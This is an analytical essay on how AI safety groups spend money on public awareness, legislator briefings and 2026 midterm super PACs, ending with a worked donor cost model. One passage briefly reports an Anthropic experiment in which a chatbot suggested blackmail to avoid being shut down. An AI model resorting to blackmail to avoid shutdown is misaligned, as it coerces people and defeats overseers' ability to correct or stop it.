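AI safety donors had funded research, training and access to elite institutions for about a decade before the open letters of 2023 brought warnings about extreme risk to the public. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had specialised in technical research, said it now expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. MIRI described communications as support for its policy goal.

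MIRI's goal was for the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its communications strategy, it named policymakers and their staff as its main audience, but thought that reaching only them would be expensive and probably not enough. Some policymakers can't judge technical claims, so MIRI also wanted to persuade their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. And because elected officials want to please voters, it wanted the public to call for regulation.

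Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because other groups were already making a milder case in public, though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also feared that normal bargaining would reduce any law to "ineffective compromises" unless legislators understood why it was asking for so much. It decided not to invest in protests, which it thought did not suit its strengths, and planned a short book for general readers. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in 2025.

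ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, does both broad awareness work and targeted policy work. According to ControlAI (2026), its team of fewer than 15 people briefed more than 200 legislators between December 2024 and January 2026. It started with unsolicited approaches to every member of the UK Parliament. In the same period it worked with creators on 14 videos and built online tools that help people write to their legislators. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 legislators and more than 90 US congressional offices.

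The Future of Life Institute pays creators directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on a digital media programme and had funded 30 projects about a year after launching it. Videos about extinction are among the most visible things the movement pays for, but this programme's planned budget of $1.2 million a year is less than a thousandth of the roughly $1.8 billion that safety funders expected to give in 2026.

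### Views, opinions and votes

Campaigners can easily count a video's views, but viewers may watch it without changing their minds. ControlAI's own YouTube videos attracted just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make attracted 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored attracted 1.8 million. Hank Green, whose show took the sponsorship, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

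In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare what donors get for their money. They multiplied the minutes that people spent watching each channel by three weights:

- how influential the audience is
- how well the videos convey their message
- how close that message is to the one the donor wants people to hear.

Good channels delivered about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and advertising on YouTube about 8. This comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because only their minutes are weighted. One creator objected that his score should have been 389 rather than 18, and that people watch about 12% of his typical podcast, not the third that Chen and Abramovitch had assumed. A reply called *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*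 argued that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

The weight for influence allows a rough comparison with briefings. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), the head of ControlAI's work in Canada reports giving more than 200 briefings since July 2025. At half an hour each, 200 briefings come to 6,000 minutes. If the work cost $100,000, the same money would buy 15 to 30 million weighted minutes of good video. The briefings would then be better value only if a minute of a legislator's attention was worth more than 2,500 to 5,000 minutes of an average person's. A Canadian MP represents about 120,000 people, so such a weight is not absurd. But nobody has measured it, and the comparison depends almost entirely on it.

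There is less evidence about whether campaigns change opinions. Noah Wilson, who argues for mass outreach, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. However, he had no control group that read nothing, and asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family.

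| What the figure measures | Campaign or study | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Two videos that ControlAI paid for | 3.4 million |
| Opinions | Wilson's readers | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Messages to legislators | ControlAI, US and UK | More than 160,000, from over 30,000 people |
| Briefings | ControlAI, Canada | More than 135 legislators |
| Legislators' public support | ControlAI, Canada | More than 40 |
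| Legislators' support | ControlAI, UK | More than 110 |

ControlAI says that about half of the UK legislators it briefs go on to support its campaign. Those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and signing a statement commits them to little. ControlAI also credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada's Parliament, but does not claim to have changed a law. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

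### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has an explanation for why persuading officials in private may not be enough. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters paid no attention to these rules, and organised managers usually got the ones they wanted. Culpepper argued that when voters don't care about an issue, politicians gain little by mastering it, so they defer to the people who know it best, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Once the issue becomes prominent, expertise and lobbying count for less because politicians have to worry about voters.

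AI companies are well equipped for quiet politics. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, much as Culpepper does, that as long as AI ranks low among voters' priorities, elites and institutions will decide policy and will probably favour the industry.

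However, the argument applies to the salience of a particular decision. Voters can be terrified of superintelligence without knowing which models an audit rule covers or who may carry out the audits. Extinction warnings might therefore force a legislature to pass something while leaving the companies' lobbyists to settle the details. Extinction also has no special role in Culpepper's theory, so public anger about chatbots and children could raise a decision's salience just as well.

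### The risks of going public

A public campaign can make an issue partisan. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. If one party adopts a cause, the other may block laws that some of its members would have accepted before. Publicity also gives opponents something to attack. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has started his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI.

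Campaigners also lose control of what people hear. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. A researcher who wants legislators to require better testing might have preferred a smaller audience that understood the experiment more accurately.

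Coxon's warning reached more people than any of these videos, but it raised alarm without making a request. Forlini judged it "more likely to create anxiety than change". Coxon proposed no legislation, identified no project that someone could shut down and named no executive who should resign. On the day he posted, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban the technology. Coxon's post did not mention these bills, which millions of frightened people could have asked their representatives to support.

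### The price of access

Targeted work avoids most of these problems because a lobbyist can choose the listener, correct misunderstandings and finish with a specific request. It can also be done with few staff. In Canada, one person briefed about 30% of the country's legislators in less than a year and a half. But the lobbyist has to get the meeting, and a group with one employee in a country can't match a company that has dozens.

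People who depend on access to AI companies may also propose weaker measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in the safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. He rejected the idea that people in the movement raise the alarm to help the companies. A safety group that relies on a company for research data, jobs for its alumni and invitations to private meetings has reason to prefer a reporting requirement to a ban, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

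Some of the money for targeted policy work comes from a company that the proposed rules would regulate. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports state AI laws and opposes replacing them with weak federal ones, according to WYSU (2026). Rivals already accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, and the gift makes that accusation easier to believe, even if Anthropic's motives are sincere.

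### Outside lobbying

Many groups use public pressure to strengthen their private lobbying. In *Outside Lobbying* (1998), the political scientist Ken Kollman found that they do this both to show policymakers that their constituents already care about an issue and to make more constituents care. Letters and rallies can convince a legislator because they take effort, and a group with little support would struggle to produce many. Kollman also thought that groups could change how much people care about an issue more easily than which side they take.

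AI regulation looks well suited to this approach, since most people favour it but few rank it among their top concerns. A group could run a campaign in the district of an undecided committee chair, help voters there contact the chair's office, and then send a lobbyist with a draft amendment. The chair would then have both a reason to listen and a specific change to make. Because such a campaign needs attention from only one district, it should also take less attention from other issues than a national campaign would.

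ControlAI's letter-writing tools resemble this, but the signal is fairly weak. Spread evenly among the 1,185 members of the House of Commons and the US Congress, the 160,000 messages would have averaged about two per member per week. The average participant sent five, which suggests each message took little effort. A legislator's staff may pay more attention to ten people at a local meeting.

### Starting with jobs and children

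Trippenbach and colleagues propose that awareness campaigns start with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test, rather than with extinction. Campaigners would direct the resulting public pressure towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. After a teenager's suicide, for example, they would ask for safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An agency that learned to enforce these rules on companion chatbots could later apply them to more dangerous systems.

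They would also aim at people who are likely to act. In their survey of five countries, they identified a group they call "World Guardians", equivalent to 31 million adults, who vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations. Another group, about 20 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a lot, fear for their jobs and often join protests. A campaign directed at these two groups would fall between mass outreach and targeted policy work.

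MIRI's strategy suggests a reply. MIRI argues that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a group invites this suspicion if it talks about children while thinking mainly about extinction. MIRI also expects a milder message to produce milder laws. A legislator who acts because of a suicide linked to a chatbot can require age checks, feel that the problem is solved, and have no reason to consider limiting frontier models.

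Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge the second danger, warning that campaigns could stall at "shallow or symbolic interventions" such as parental controls, or provoke the industry into fighting back. The state laws of 2026 partly confirm this, since only California requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. So public concern about children can produce the kind of rule the proposal needs, but it usually hasn't done so.

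The honesty objection depends on who is speaking. A parents' group that campaigns for audits hides nothing. A safety group can also avoid the objection by stating both of its reasons, as in the script Engagious tested.

### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs put far more money into the dispute than any of the video campaigns. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This spending mixes the two strategies, because the advertisements reach a mass audience but are meant to put particular people in Congress or make sitting members afraid to cross the groups.

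Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives started a third group, Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

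The next table shows some of the races. The figures for Nebraska and for House races outside New York come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15M for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1M against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.8M for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
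| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
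| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

In the four November races between a Republican and a Democrat, the Republican lost regardless of which side of the AI dispute had offered support. Public First could count Colorado as a victory and Alabama as a defeat, but a national swing towards the Democrats, who won control of Congress, explains both. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centres contributed to that swing. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI probably influenced the election, but the clearest evidence concerns the immediate harm from data centres rather than the risk of extinction.

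The New York primary is a better test because both candidates belonged to the same party. It was also the only race up to that point in which both sides of the AI dispute had fought, according to Fortune (2026). Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost even though his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One victory is weak evidence too, but it shows that a Republican can support AI rules and still win.

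Success rates are even less informative, because a group can raise its rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

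The industry seems to have been disappointed by its political spending. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. But the spending may still influence Congress. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power comes from legislators' fear of them, and an incumbent who saw $8 million spent in one primary may avoid sponsoring an AI bill without saying why. Votes on federal preemption in 2027 will be a better measure of either network's influence than the November results.

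### A worked choice

A donor choosing between the two strategies needs to know how much awareness work harms other causes. For example, suppose all bills are equally valuable and the donor has a fixed budget.

- Targeted work would raise one bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points.
- Awareness work would raise the chances of six AI bills by 0.5 points each, 3 points in total. It would also lower the chances of three unrelated bills by c points each, because it takes attention or committee time from them.

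Awareness work is the better choice if 3 − 3c is greater than 2, which means c is below a third of a point.

| Loss to each unrelated bill (c) | Net gain from awareness work | Gain from targeted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Critics and defenders of extinction warnings are in effect arguing about c, but most of the research instead measures things like how worried people are or how often they tweet. An issue could lose half its tweets without changing c if the committee working on it carried on as before. To estimate c from changes in attention, the donor needs to know how much attention the unrelated bill loses and how much that attention would have helped it.

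Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that news coverage raises the chance of disaster relief by up to 16 percentage points on average, and by around 70 for disasters that get covered only when there is little other news. Suppose bills behaved the same way, and an awareness campaign made an unrelated bill 2 points less likely to get coverage. Then c would be 2% of 16, or 0.32 points, just low enough to favor awareness work. For a bill that depended heavily on coverage, c would be 1.4 points, and targeted work would be far better. Bills take months and disaster declarations can take days, so the true figures could be much lower. Researchers have not estimated either effect for AI bills.

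Measuring c directly from legislative records is hardly possible. About 12% of the AI bills that states considered in 2025 became law. To reliably detect a fall of a third of a percentage point in that rate, a researcher would need about 150,000 bills affected by a campaign and as many unaffected ones. States introduced a little over 1,500 AI bills in 2026. Studies of news coverage, hearing time and the link between the two are more practical.

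The answer depends just as much on the benefits. If awareness work added only 0.3 points to each of the six bills, it would add 1.8 points in total, and targeted work would be better even if awareness work crowded out nothing. If the campaign helped unrelated bills, as a campaign on jobs and children might, c would be negative and the case for awareness work would be stronger. Targeted work can also displace bills, since a lobbyist who gets a hearing takes the slot from someone else. If that took half a point from another bill, targeted work would have a net gain of only 1.5 points, and awareness work would be better as long as c stayed below half a point.

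The donor could also split the budget. If half the money buys half the effect, and c is a third of a point, an even split gains 2 points, the same as spending everything on either strategy. But if letters from constituents make a lobbyist's briefing even slightly more persuasive, as Kollman's account implies, the split gains more than either strategy alone. If c is zero, the letters would have to make the briefings at least 50% more effective for the split to beat spending everything on awareness work.
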